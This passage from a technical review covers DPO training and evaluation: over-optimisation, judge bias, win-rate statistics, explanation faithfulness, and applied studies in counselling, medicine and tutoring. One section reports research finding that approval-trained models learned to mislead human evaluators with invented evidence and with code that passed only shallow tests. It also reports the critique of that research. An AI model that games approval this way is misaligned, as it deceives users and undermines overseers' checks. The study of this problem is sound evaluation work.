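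*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a version of DPO that uses groups of eight outputs. The average score on mathematics tests was 38.2 after 200 steps and zero after 1,139, so someone who checked only the earlier checkpoint could have thought the run moderately successful. With an added SFT term, the score was 50.6 after 500 steps and 46.5 at the end. With beta also raised from 2 to 10, the late drop was only from 51.2 to 50.4.

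The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide for choosing training settings. Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest held-out loss for each model size and compared it with the alternatives on chat benchmarks. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, these choices averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss performed worst. This is partly because beta changes the scale of the loss, but the loss was still unreliable when they compared only runs with the same beta.

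A better test is to save the model at regular intervals and judge each version's answers to new prompts. If quality peaks early, the developer can keep that version, reduce the learning rate, raise beta or make fewer passes over the data. Switching to IPO is not enough, since it also over-optimises, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with it too.

The best version also depends on what the developer measures. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave the best chat answers, while 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best results on tests with fixed answers. Likewise, the version whose explanations readers find clearest may not be the most accurate, so developers should score every saved version for both clarity and accuracy and reject any that makes more factual errors than the SFT model.

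## Testing whether the trained model's output is better

A falling loss is weak evidence that DPO has improved a model's explanations, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of existing texts, while users will ask the model to write new ones.

A higher score from the judge that labelled the training pairs is only slightly better evidence, because the model has learned that judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. The same problem arises when the people who labelled the pairs also evaluate the model's output.

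### A fair comparison

The test needs prompts that differ in substance from those used in training. If the training data includes "Why does ice float?", then "Why do ice cubes stay at the top of a glass?" tests little more than memory. Holding out whole topics, such as tides, avoids this problem. Developers should set the test prompts aside before they collect any preference pairs, and use a different set to choose beta, the learning rate and which saved version of the model to keep.

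The natural baseline is the SFT model that DPO started from, run with the same instructions and sampling temperature. Beating an older public model is much weaker evidence that DPO helped, since SFT alone might have been enough to beat it.

The evaluators should have had no part in the labelling and should not know which model wrote which text. Software should also randomise the order of the explanations. If two models are equally good but a judge picks the first text 60 per cent of the time, a new model whose text always comes first appears to win 60 per cent of comparisons. With random order, it wins 50 per cent on average. Randomising removes this false advantage but can also hide some or all of a real one, because a judge that always picked the first text would give every model 50 per cent on average.

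With a judge model, it is easy to present every pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. If the judge's two decisions in this example were independent, they would disagree on 52 per cent of pairs, which would be a good reason to use a different judge.

Judge models can also give higher scores to texts that are long, sound confident, or resemble their own output. This last bias matters most when the chosen outputs came from the judge's model family, because DPO has then trained the policy to imitate that style. Using a judge from another family reduces the risk, although models trained on similar data may share some biases. In the 2023 summary experiment, instructing GPT-4 to look for concise summaries when judging changed which method won. Developers should therefore settle the judge's instructions before they see any results, and have people judge a sample of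 the same pairs.

### How many comparisons are enough

If the new model wins a share *p* of *n* independent comparisons, the approximate 95 per cent interval for its true win rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 58 per cent over 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.049 and the interval runs from about 48 to 68 per cent. That includes 50 per cent, so the models may be equally good. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many comparisons.

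| Comparisons | 95% interval for an observed win rate of 58% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 44% to 72% |
| 100 | 48% to 68% |
| 200 | 51% to 65% |
| 400 | 53% to 63% |
| 1,000 | 55% to 61% |

A test with 100 comparisons is also likely to miss a real improvement. If the true win rate is 58 per cent, the result will be statistically significant only about a third of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, a test needs about 300 comparisons, or about 780 if the true win rate is 55 per cent.

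Ties complicate the calculation. Suppose the new model wins 40 comparisons, loses 24 and ties 36. Counting each tie as half a win gives 58 per cent again, with an interval of 50 to 66 per cent. Dropping the ties gives 62.5 per cent, with an interval of 51 to 74 per cent. The second figure is higher but leaves out more than a third of the cases. Either method is acceptable if the developers choose it in advance and report the number of ties.

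The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If four people judge each of 50 pairs, their 200 verdicts carry less information than verdicts on 200 different pairs. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 are equivalent to about 80 independent ones, and the interval around 58 per cent widens to between 47 and 69 per cent. For a given budget, collecting one judgement on each of many prompts gives a more precise estimate of the win rate than collecting several on each of fewer prompts.

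When a developer picks the saved version with the highest win rate, that rate tends to overstate how good the version is. Suppose ten versions are all exactly as good as the SFT model, and the developer runs 100 separate comparisons against it for each. The highest of the ten win rates will be about 58 per cent on average, purely by chance. The developer therefore has to test the chosen version again on fresh prompts and report that second result.

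### Length and errors

Since DPO often makes outputs longer, an overall win rate can hide where the wins come from. These made-up results come from 200 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Wins for the new model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New explanation at least 20% longer | 120 | 80 | 67% |
| Similar length | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 116 | 58% |

The overall result is statistically significant, but the whole advantage comes from prompts where the new model wrote more. The extra sentences may be useful, and the prompts that produced texts of similar length may differ from the rest in other ways. A cleaner test would be to repeat the comparison with the same word limit for both models.

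Errors need to be counted separately, by someone who knows the subject. Suppose the old model makes errors on 10 of 200 prompts and the new one on 16, including 4 that the old model also got wrong. Training has then fixed the errors on 6 prompts and introduced errors on 12. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 24 per cent of the time, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that training made the model less accurate. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in 100 explanations, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

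### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. They used PPO rather than DPO. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward model that scored its output was trained either on people's assessments of such arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the other task, they rewarded a coding model for programs that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the quick checks people had made in a pilot study.

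The researchers then paid 35 readers and 10 students to judge the model's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in share of all outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
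|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. To compare wrong outputs fairly, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

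The main objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs, which they say made the RLHF setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

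Their critique doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models, but it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The three-minute time limit also matters, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Readers therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument. This is a harsh test, but people who ask for an explanation of something they don't understand are often in a similar position.

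DPO learns from the same kind of approval, so it will also learn to produce persuasive falsehoods if they were preferred to dull truths in its training pairs. Training on a fixed set of pairs may be less risky than PPO because the policy isn't rewarded for generating new text that fools a scorer, but online DPO loses that protection. Neither Wen's experiments nor the critique tested either version of DPO.

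Developers can still copy the measurement by giving readers explanations that an expert has already checked, asking whether each is correct, and comparing how many of the wrong ones readers accept from the old model and from the new. A model that errs in 5 per cent of its explanations produces only about 100 wrong ones in 2,000, so this test works best on difficult questions, where errors are more common.

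### Can readers answer new questions?

A more direct test is whether people know more after reading an explanation. In the study that found only 18 per cent of explanations useful, Joshi and colleagues also tested whether an explanation written for one question helped people answer another. People answered the new question, read the explanation of the original one, and answered the new question again.

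There were three kinds of new question. Some rephrased the original question. Others needed the same facts but had the opposite answer. For example, one explanation said that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland because it covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85. The new question asked whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The third kind shared only a step of the reasoning. For example, an explanation of why fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health was paired with a question about oranges.

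Explanations that had corrected people's answers to the original question also helped them answer new ones. Explanations that had left people with a wrong answer often made them do worse on the new questions than they did without help. This is partly to be expected, because the new questions were so similar to the original. When people had already known the original answer, the explanation helped them about as much as one that had corrected an answer on rephrased and reversed questions, but less on questions that shared only part of the reasoning.

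Simpler measures did not predict which explanations would help readers. Usefulness had almost no association with whether the model's own answer was right (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1) or with how similar the explanation was to a human-written one (0.041). T5-Large gave the most correct answers, but its explanations also left readers with a wrong answer most often, 44 per cent of the time compared with 26 per cent for GPT-3.

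Joshi and colleagues then replaced the readers with small language models that answered the new questions with and without the explanation. This automatic score's association with human usefulness was stronger but still weak, at 0.227. When they used the score as a reward to train T5-Large further, the share of useful explanations rose from 15 to 17 per cent and the share that left readers wrong fell from 44 to 40 per cent, but accuracy on the questions themselves fell by 2 points. A developer could use such a score to label DPO pairs, but would then need a different test for the trained model's output.

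A better way to compare two models is to assign readers at random to explanations from the old model, explanations from the new one, or no explanation, and then ask everyone the same questions. The group without explanations is necessary because people sometimes correct a yes-or-no answer just by trying again. If 60 per cent of answers are right after the old explanations and 66 per cent after the new ones, the test needs about 1,000 answers in each of those two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than a preference test needs, but a persuasive false explanation can't easily raise the share of right answers.

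### Can readers predict the model?

When a model explains its own answer, the corresponding test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there, so its explanation, though reasonable, gave a false picture of the model.

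The researchers had language models write ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question, using common sense to fill gaps, and the researchers dropped questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered as its explanation implied. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision averaged 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and about 82 per cent for GPT-4. When the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the test can detect bad explanations.

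People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. The raters were therefore responding to something real in the explanations, but it had little to do with whether the explanations predicted the model's behaviour. Noise may explain part of the gap between these correlations, because each precision score came from only about six usable questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on human approval may not make explanations more predictive. They did not test this by training a model, but a developer who runs DPO on labels that reflect only what readers like has no reason to expect precision to improve.

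A precision of 80 per cent may be weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly. A well-informed person who always predicted the correct answer might have done nearly as well without any explanation.

### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

Later researchers added the missing baseline by having each predictor guess both with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

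$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *a* is the predictor's accuracy. If it rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.3. Across 18 models, explanations produced 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement from the explanations of models without special training. Mayne's results probably differ because of the tasks. Mayne's models made decisions from short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the changed profile differed in at most two features. An explanation that names the deciding features directly helps to predict the effect of such changes. Even so, results ranged from 43 per cent of the possible improvement on a diabetes task to 6 per cent on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma,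 GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped. For the models reported in detail, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in open-ended replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. Predictors had to say whether a given edit would change the behaviour. When a name causes a model's mistake, the model's explanation is unlikely to mention the name. Both results could therefore be right, because explanations may be informative about routine decisions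 but not about surprising ones, which are the ones people most want explained.

The measured improvement also depends on who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave StrategyQA explanations to 28 people and two judge models. The people improved by 2 points, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. The weaker judge model improved by about 31 points and the stronger one by 15. The judges may have improved partly because they became more willing to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 per cent without explanations, which is worse than random guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer.

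In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth asked GPT-5 mini to predict models' answers to questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Neither their StrategyQA study nor Chen's had found a clear difference between the two kinds. In the new study, GPT-5 mini had to predict the exact wording of an answer, or that the model would decline to give one, and the reasoning often revealed how the model treated questions the passage didn't answer. Rewriting a list of influential passages as fluent prose did not help, and the prose raised accuracy less than a stiff template quoting the most important sentence.

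| Study | Task | Predictor | Change in accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Two-way decisions from short profiles | Five language models | +4 to +11 points |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions | 28 people | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions | Two judge models | +15 to +32 points |
| Hong and Roth, passages | Short answers from a text | GPT-5 mini | +18 to +24 points (reasoning first), +3 to +4 (explanation afterwards) |
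| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected behaviour in open-ended replies | Five language models | None |

Much of the benefit also comes from information about the task rather than about the particular model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, predictors still got 28 to 33 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 30 to 36 per cent with the model's own. In the passage study, Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for those of two other models. A test of whether DPO has made explanations more faithful should include this control, because a model that had merely learned to state more relevant facts would also score higher.

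Judge models are a doubtful substitute for human predictors. In Chen's study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but it only had to identify what an explanation implied. When Hong and Roth had people and a judge model predict a model's yes-or-no answers, their predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time. The judges also tended to give the model's first answer as their prediction, so the test needs many follow-up questions on which the model changes its answer.

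Using a stronger predictor can even reverse the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write detailed accounts of their own behaviour. These accounts helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, which did better when they read only the conversation.

Human predictors should also report how confident they are. When Hong and Roth's 28 participants saw explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. One participant abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which had no bearing on the model's next answer. If a DPO model's explanations raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, developers should count that against the model, even if it wins the preference test.

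## DPO on advice, dialogue and other open-ended writing

Researchers have applied DPO to replies for people in distress, counselling, advice for carers, answers to questions about policy, and clinical notes. No program can check most of this writing, as was true of the summaries and dialogue in the original experiments. The studies differ most in who judged the writing, and several used language models both to build the preference pairs and to score the results.

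### Replies to people in distress

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to draft replies to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis seek peer support. They began with SFT on 42,503 upvoted comments. For the first round of DPO, they paired comments in the top 2 per cent by vote score (chosen) with comments in the bottom 15 per cent from the same thread (rejected). They also paired popular human comments with the SFT model's own replies, always rejecting the model's. This gave 4,390 pairs.

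Crowd workers then rated 840 responses for readability, empathy, connection, actionability (practical guidance) and safety, each on a five-point scale. The responses were Reddit comments, replies from GPT-5-nano and replies from the new model. Kim and colleagues averaged each response's five ratings, compared responses to the same post, and dropped ties and conflicting cases. They trained the model again on the resulting 675 pairs, then collected ratings of its replies to a separate set of posts.

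| Average rating | New model, round one | GPT-5-nano, round one | New model, round two | GPT-5-nano, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 4.34 |
| Connection | 3.98 | 3.87 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| Actionability | 4.04 | 4.39 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| Safety | 4.47 | 4.52 | 4.49 | 4.59 |

The model's scores from the two rounds are not comparable because the posts were different. Even the Reddit comments, which were not affected by training, fell from 2.69 to 1.94 on connection. Against GPT-5-nano, a better baseline, the model's deficit in actionability shrank from 0.35 to 0.08, while its small leads in empathy and connection hardly changed. Readability seems to have worsened, since the model's lead over Reddit comments fell from 22 to 15 per cent.

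The second round therefore mainly added practical advice, possibly by making replies longer. The average reply grew from 239 to 331 words, more than twice the length of GPT-5-nano's. Nobody compared the two versions of the model on the same posts.

The two rounds also favored different responses. In the first, human comments were always preferred to the model's. In the second, if each post had three of the 840 responses, at least 395 of the 675 pairs compared a Reddit comment with a model's reply, and the ratings suggest that the model's reply was usually preferred.

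Neither set of ratings included the SFT model, so the study can't show how much DPO added to ordinary fine-tuning. A model could beat Reddit comments without training on preference pairs. Kim and colleagues used SFT alone to train a second model to revise comments that people had drafted, and readers preferred its revisions to the originals in 82 per cent of 211 comparisons.

The safety ratings reflect only crowd workers' impressions of the replies, and a worker could easily mistake unsolicited medical advice for helpful guidance. On a separate set of 100 counselling questions, GPT-4.1 gave the model 0.10 for such advice, where lower is better. GPT-4 had scored 0.01 in an earlier study.

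### Counselling

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, had four language models answer each of about 23,000 messages from clients. GPT-4o scored the replies on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and support for the client's autonomy. Pairs of replies whose scores differed by at least one point became the training data, 34,329 pairs in all. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs from the full dataset. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 184 of them and the other on 170, though agreement is easier to reach when pairs with close scores have already been removed.

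With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's replies beat GPT-4o's own 29 per cent of the time before DPO, 73 per cent after DPO and 87 per cent after iterative DPO. When the models had to match the length of GPT-4o's replies, the figures were 19, 49 and 77 per cent. Ordinary DPO thus only brought the model level with GPT-4o at equal length, though this was still a large improvement.

The therapists' verdicts are better evidence than GPT-4o's because GPT-4o had also labelled the training pairs. The therapists compared 200 pairs of replies in random order and preferred the iterative DPO model overall, with and without the length limit. However, GPT-4o did better on clarity when the trained model had no length limit. The study covers single replies, not whole conversations, and Zhang and colleagues want a therapist to review each reply before a client sees it.

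Training can improve one quality of a reply at the expense of another. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, studied motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. A counsellor can fail by arguing with the client or by dropping the subject. The researchers built pairs from 298 points in real sessions where the client resisted change, and rejected replies that argued. A judge model then compared each trained version's replies with the untrained model's on 142 new cases. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

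| Version | Judged more respectful of the client | Judged better at keeping the goal in view |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with an added instruction | 81% | 45% |
| SFT on good replies | 52% | 35% |
| DPO against arguing | 61% | 40% |

One client said that he drank five or six beers over a whole evening. The model without DPO training replied that this could still be binge drinking, whereas the DPO model agreed with him that the total amount was not what mattered. DPO made all three models tested pursue the goal less strongly, but made only two of them more respectful.

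Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker pursuit of the goal to the preference against arguing. In support of this, DPO did no harm when the rejected replies gave in to the client. But SFT on good replies alone weakened the pursuit of the goal even more, so the good examples may also be part of the cause. The most useful result for a developer is in the top row, where one instruction in the prompt improved respect more than DPO did. It therefore makes sense to try a better prompt before paying for judgements.

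Three people with counselling training checked the judge model's judgements. They barely agreed with one another about keeping the goal in view (a kappa of 0.13) and agreed moderately about respect (0.42). In direct comparisons, their majority agreed with the judge in 76 and 71 per cent of the decided cases.

### Healthcare dialogue scored by software

In *Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 questions about dementia and caregiving. The researchers asked for complex terminology, prescriptions, a "rude, cold tone" and 200 tokens in the rejected answer, and simple words, no prescriptions, a friendly tone and 100 tokens in the chosen one. They then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 other questions, with no person judging either the training pairs or the results.

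All three models improved on the main measures. Empathy, scored from 0 to 1 by a judge model, rose by between 0.03 and 0.20. Factual correctness, which a judge model scored against a reference answer, rose by between 0.05 and 0.20. The school grade needed to read the answers fell by between 0.7 and 2.6 years. Formality, which the researchers used as a stand-in for politeness, fell in Mistral but rose in the other two models.

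The readability result is the most reliable, though the formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it can't detect false statements.

The factual gain is harder to interpret. The instructions required accuracy in both answers, so the pairs provided little training signal for improving accuracy. The gain may have arisen because shorter answers contained fewer claims that could conflict with the reference.

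Llama's empathy score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 according to the text, but from 0.696 to 0.725 according to the table. DeepSeek's empathy scores, 0.522 before training and 0.720 after, are identical to its scores for factual correctness, which looks like a copying error.

Even if the figures are correct, they depend on how well a judge model can rate empathy. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) compared four judge models with three raters trained in psychiatry, using ten replies to each of 1,000 messages. The judges' scores were systematically too high. They were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. *aipsy-judge* (2026) likewise found that none of three frontier models was reliable for grading safety in mental-health conversations. The scores in *Empathy by Design* therefore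 support the claim that DPO made the answers simpler, and probably friendlier, but they don't establish that carers could trust the answers more.

Rejected answers written specifically for training may also change a model's writing less than its ranking accuracy suggests. When Chen and colleagues used only scripted bad replies, their model learned to rank about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, but its writing stayed the same because it had never been likely to produce such replies.

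Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, used GPT-4o to write the rejected answers for DPO training of a model that replies to hate speech. An automatic judge scored DPO higher than SFT on the same base model in English, Italian and Basque, but lower in Spanish. In the example the researchers chose to illustrate DPO's advantage, the SFT reply was that violence by a small minority does not make all Muslims guilty, and the DPO reply was that most members of ISIS are not Muslims. They preferred the DPO reply because it drew on the background text, in which a Muslim organisation condemned the group as untrue to Islam, but the reply turned that moral condemnation into a false factual claim.

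### Questions about AI policy

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions from 947 laws, standards and other policy documents. A retriever finds relevant passages, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model writes the answer. To train this model, they generated 2,000 questions and had it answer each one twice, once with instructions to be thorough and once to be brief. People saw the source document and both answers, then picked the answer they preferred.

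Preference training did not improve the whole system's accuracy on 300 new questions. The untuned system scored 0.605 and the DPO version 0.601, a difference of about one question. Training the retriever alone gave 0.580, and training both parts gave 0.559. GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 without web search. In a separate test, the share of an answer's claims supported by the supplied text rose from 0.78 to 0.80, but such a small gain means little because the original Mistral model did the scoring.

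The way the training pairs were built helps explain the result. Both answers in each pair came from the right document, so people were mostly choosing between a long answer and a short one. In use, the retriever sometimes returned passages that were outdated or about the wrong country, and the model then gave confident wrong answers. No training pair covered these cases. Pairs in which the document lacks the answer and the chosen output states this would address the problem more directly.

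Mathur and colleagues also asked a few policy researchers to review the system's answers. The reviewers found that the answers captured the main themes but contained mistakes about how policies work, such as overstating the role of risk tiers in Turkey's AI strategy. Nobody tested whether the training achieved its goal of producing answers that people preferred to the original model's.

### Clinical tasks, with SFT as the baseline

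Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, which most of these studies do not do. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, then trained the best version of each further with DPO, using the same examples plus rejected answers. F1 in the table is a score from 0 to 1 that missed cases and false alarms both lower.

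| Task and measure | Llama: untrained, SFT, DPO | Mistral: untrained, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Diagnosis and treatment questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summaries of discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52 or 0.58, 0.66 |
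| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The paper gives two different figures for Mistral's SFT score on choosing who should answer. DPO added nothing to SFT for infections, which follow a fixed rule. The diagnosis questions are the strongest argument for using preference pairs. Each rejected answer was a wrong option from a medical exam, so it gave the model information about a specific mistake that the right answer alone does not reveal. At least two physicians graded every answer and agreed on 97 per cent of them.

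Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO allows deeper comprehension. The message tasks don't fit this explanation well. Each message goes to either a physician or a medical assistant, so once the right answer is known, the rejected answer adds no information. DPO still raised Llama's score from 0.58 to 0.74. SFT had barely improved on the untrained model there, so the SFT model may not have finished learning the task.

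Only the summaries are open-ended writing. Their scores rose by 0.13 and 0.10 points with DPO, but GPT-4 graded them and had also written the chosen summaries used in training, while the much weaker Llama 2 had written the rejected ones. The gain may therefore mean only that the models learned to write more like GPT-4. DPO also took two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

### Which qualities improved, and who confirmed it

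| Task | Who or what judged the training outputs | Clearest gain | Who checked the trained model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer support | Reddit voters, then crowd workers | Practical advice in round two | Crowd workers |
| Counselling | GPT-4o | Overall preference | Two psychotherapists |
| Motivational interviewing | Judge model | Respect for the client, in two of three models | Judge model, with three human coders on a sample |
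| Healthcare dialogue | None; a model wrote both answers to order | Simpler language | Software only |
| AI policy | People using an interface | None in accuracy | Software, and a few experts without a comparison |
| Clinical diagnosis | Exam answer key | Accuracy | Physicians |

Tone and manner improved more often than substance. A model can become warmer or simpler by changing its phrasing, and almost any pair of answers differs in phrasing. Accuracy clearly improved only in the clinical study, where the rejected answers were wrong rather than badly phrased. Both models in that study got better at the diagnosis questions and at choosing who should answer a message.

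In four of the six cases, people rated at least a sample of the outputs or compared them with an alternative, and in three of those four the raters had relevant professional training. However, the therapists were not fully independent, because they had already checked the training labels. No study measured whether the replies helped the people who received them. Only Sencar's experts in Islamic ethics and law compared open-ended writing from a DPO model with writing from its SFT starting point, and they found no statistically significant difference.

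## Explanations written for learners, readers and customers

In the clinical study, DPO improved accuracy when each rejected answer contained a specific mistake. Explanations for students need the same precision, because a friendly message about the wrong mistake may confuse a student further. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues used DPO to train a model that explains to students why their mathematics answers are wrong (*Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, released in 2023, so the scores are out of date, but their method of building preference pairs is still worth copying.

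### Feedback on wrong answers in mathematics

The data came from Eedi, a learning platform with multiple-choice questions for middle-school students. Each question had three wrong options, and for each one, teachers had written a short message to students who picked it. The researchers removed questions that needed images or had processing errors, which left 1,418. They used 850 for training, 284 for choosing settings and 284 for the final test, which covered 852 wrong answers.

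They scored each message on five yes-or-no criteria:

- Correct: it makes no false statement and is relevant to the question and the student's answer.
- Not revealing: it does not give away the right answer.
- Suggestion: it gives advice that leads towards the right answer.
- Diagnosis: it identifies the student's actual error.
- Positive: it has an encouraging tone.

The total score is

$$s = \frac{C\,(1 + N + S + D + P)}{5}$$

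where each letter stands for one criterion, in the order of the list, and is 1 if the message meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Because *C* multiplies everything else, an incorrect message scores 0 however encouraging it is. In one example, the task was to write 36 hours as a fraction of a week in its simplest form, and the student answered 18/84. The message was "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully." It is correct, keeps the answer hidden and names the error, but it offers no advice or encouragement, so it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

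For each wrong answer, the researchers already had the teacher's message, and they used older OpenAI models to generate three more. They withheld the worked solution from these models so that more of their messages would be wrong. GPT-4 scored 10,000 training messages, and any two messages about the same wrong answer became a preference pair if their scores differed.

The researchers also built hard negatives without using a judge. For each wrong answer, they marked the teacher's message about it as chosen and three other teacher messages as rejected. Two were about the other wrong answers to the same question, and one was about a randomly picked question.

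Messages about the same question often mention the same numbers and ideas, so they are hard to tell apart. Within a question, each message appears twice as the chosen response and twice as the rejected one, so a model has to learn which message fits which mistake and can't rank the pairs correctly by preferring longer, kinder or more teacher-like text.

The researchers first trained Llama 2 with SFT on the teachers' messages, then with DPO. GPT-4 scored the results. The last two columns measure overlap with the teachers' messages.

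| Source of the message | Rubric score | Correct | Diagnosis | Suggestion | Positive | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompting only | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| SFT | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| DPO on ranked messages | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| DPO with mismatches added | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
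| Teachers | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Dividing the rubric score by the share of correct messages gives the average score of the correct ones. This is 0.75 after SFT, 0.93 after DPO on ranked messages and 0.92 with mismatches added. The model therefore mainly learned to add advice and encouragement when trained on the ranked pairs. Adding the mismatches made more messages correct but did not raise the average score of the correct ones.

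The best model's total score of 0.71 was close to the teachers' 0.73, but 23 per cent of its messages were incorrect, compared with 9 per cent of the teachers'. Its total was close because it offered more suggestions and used a warmer tone, which the teachers had not known would be scored. For a student, these probably would not make up for a wrong diagnosis.

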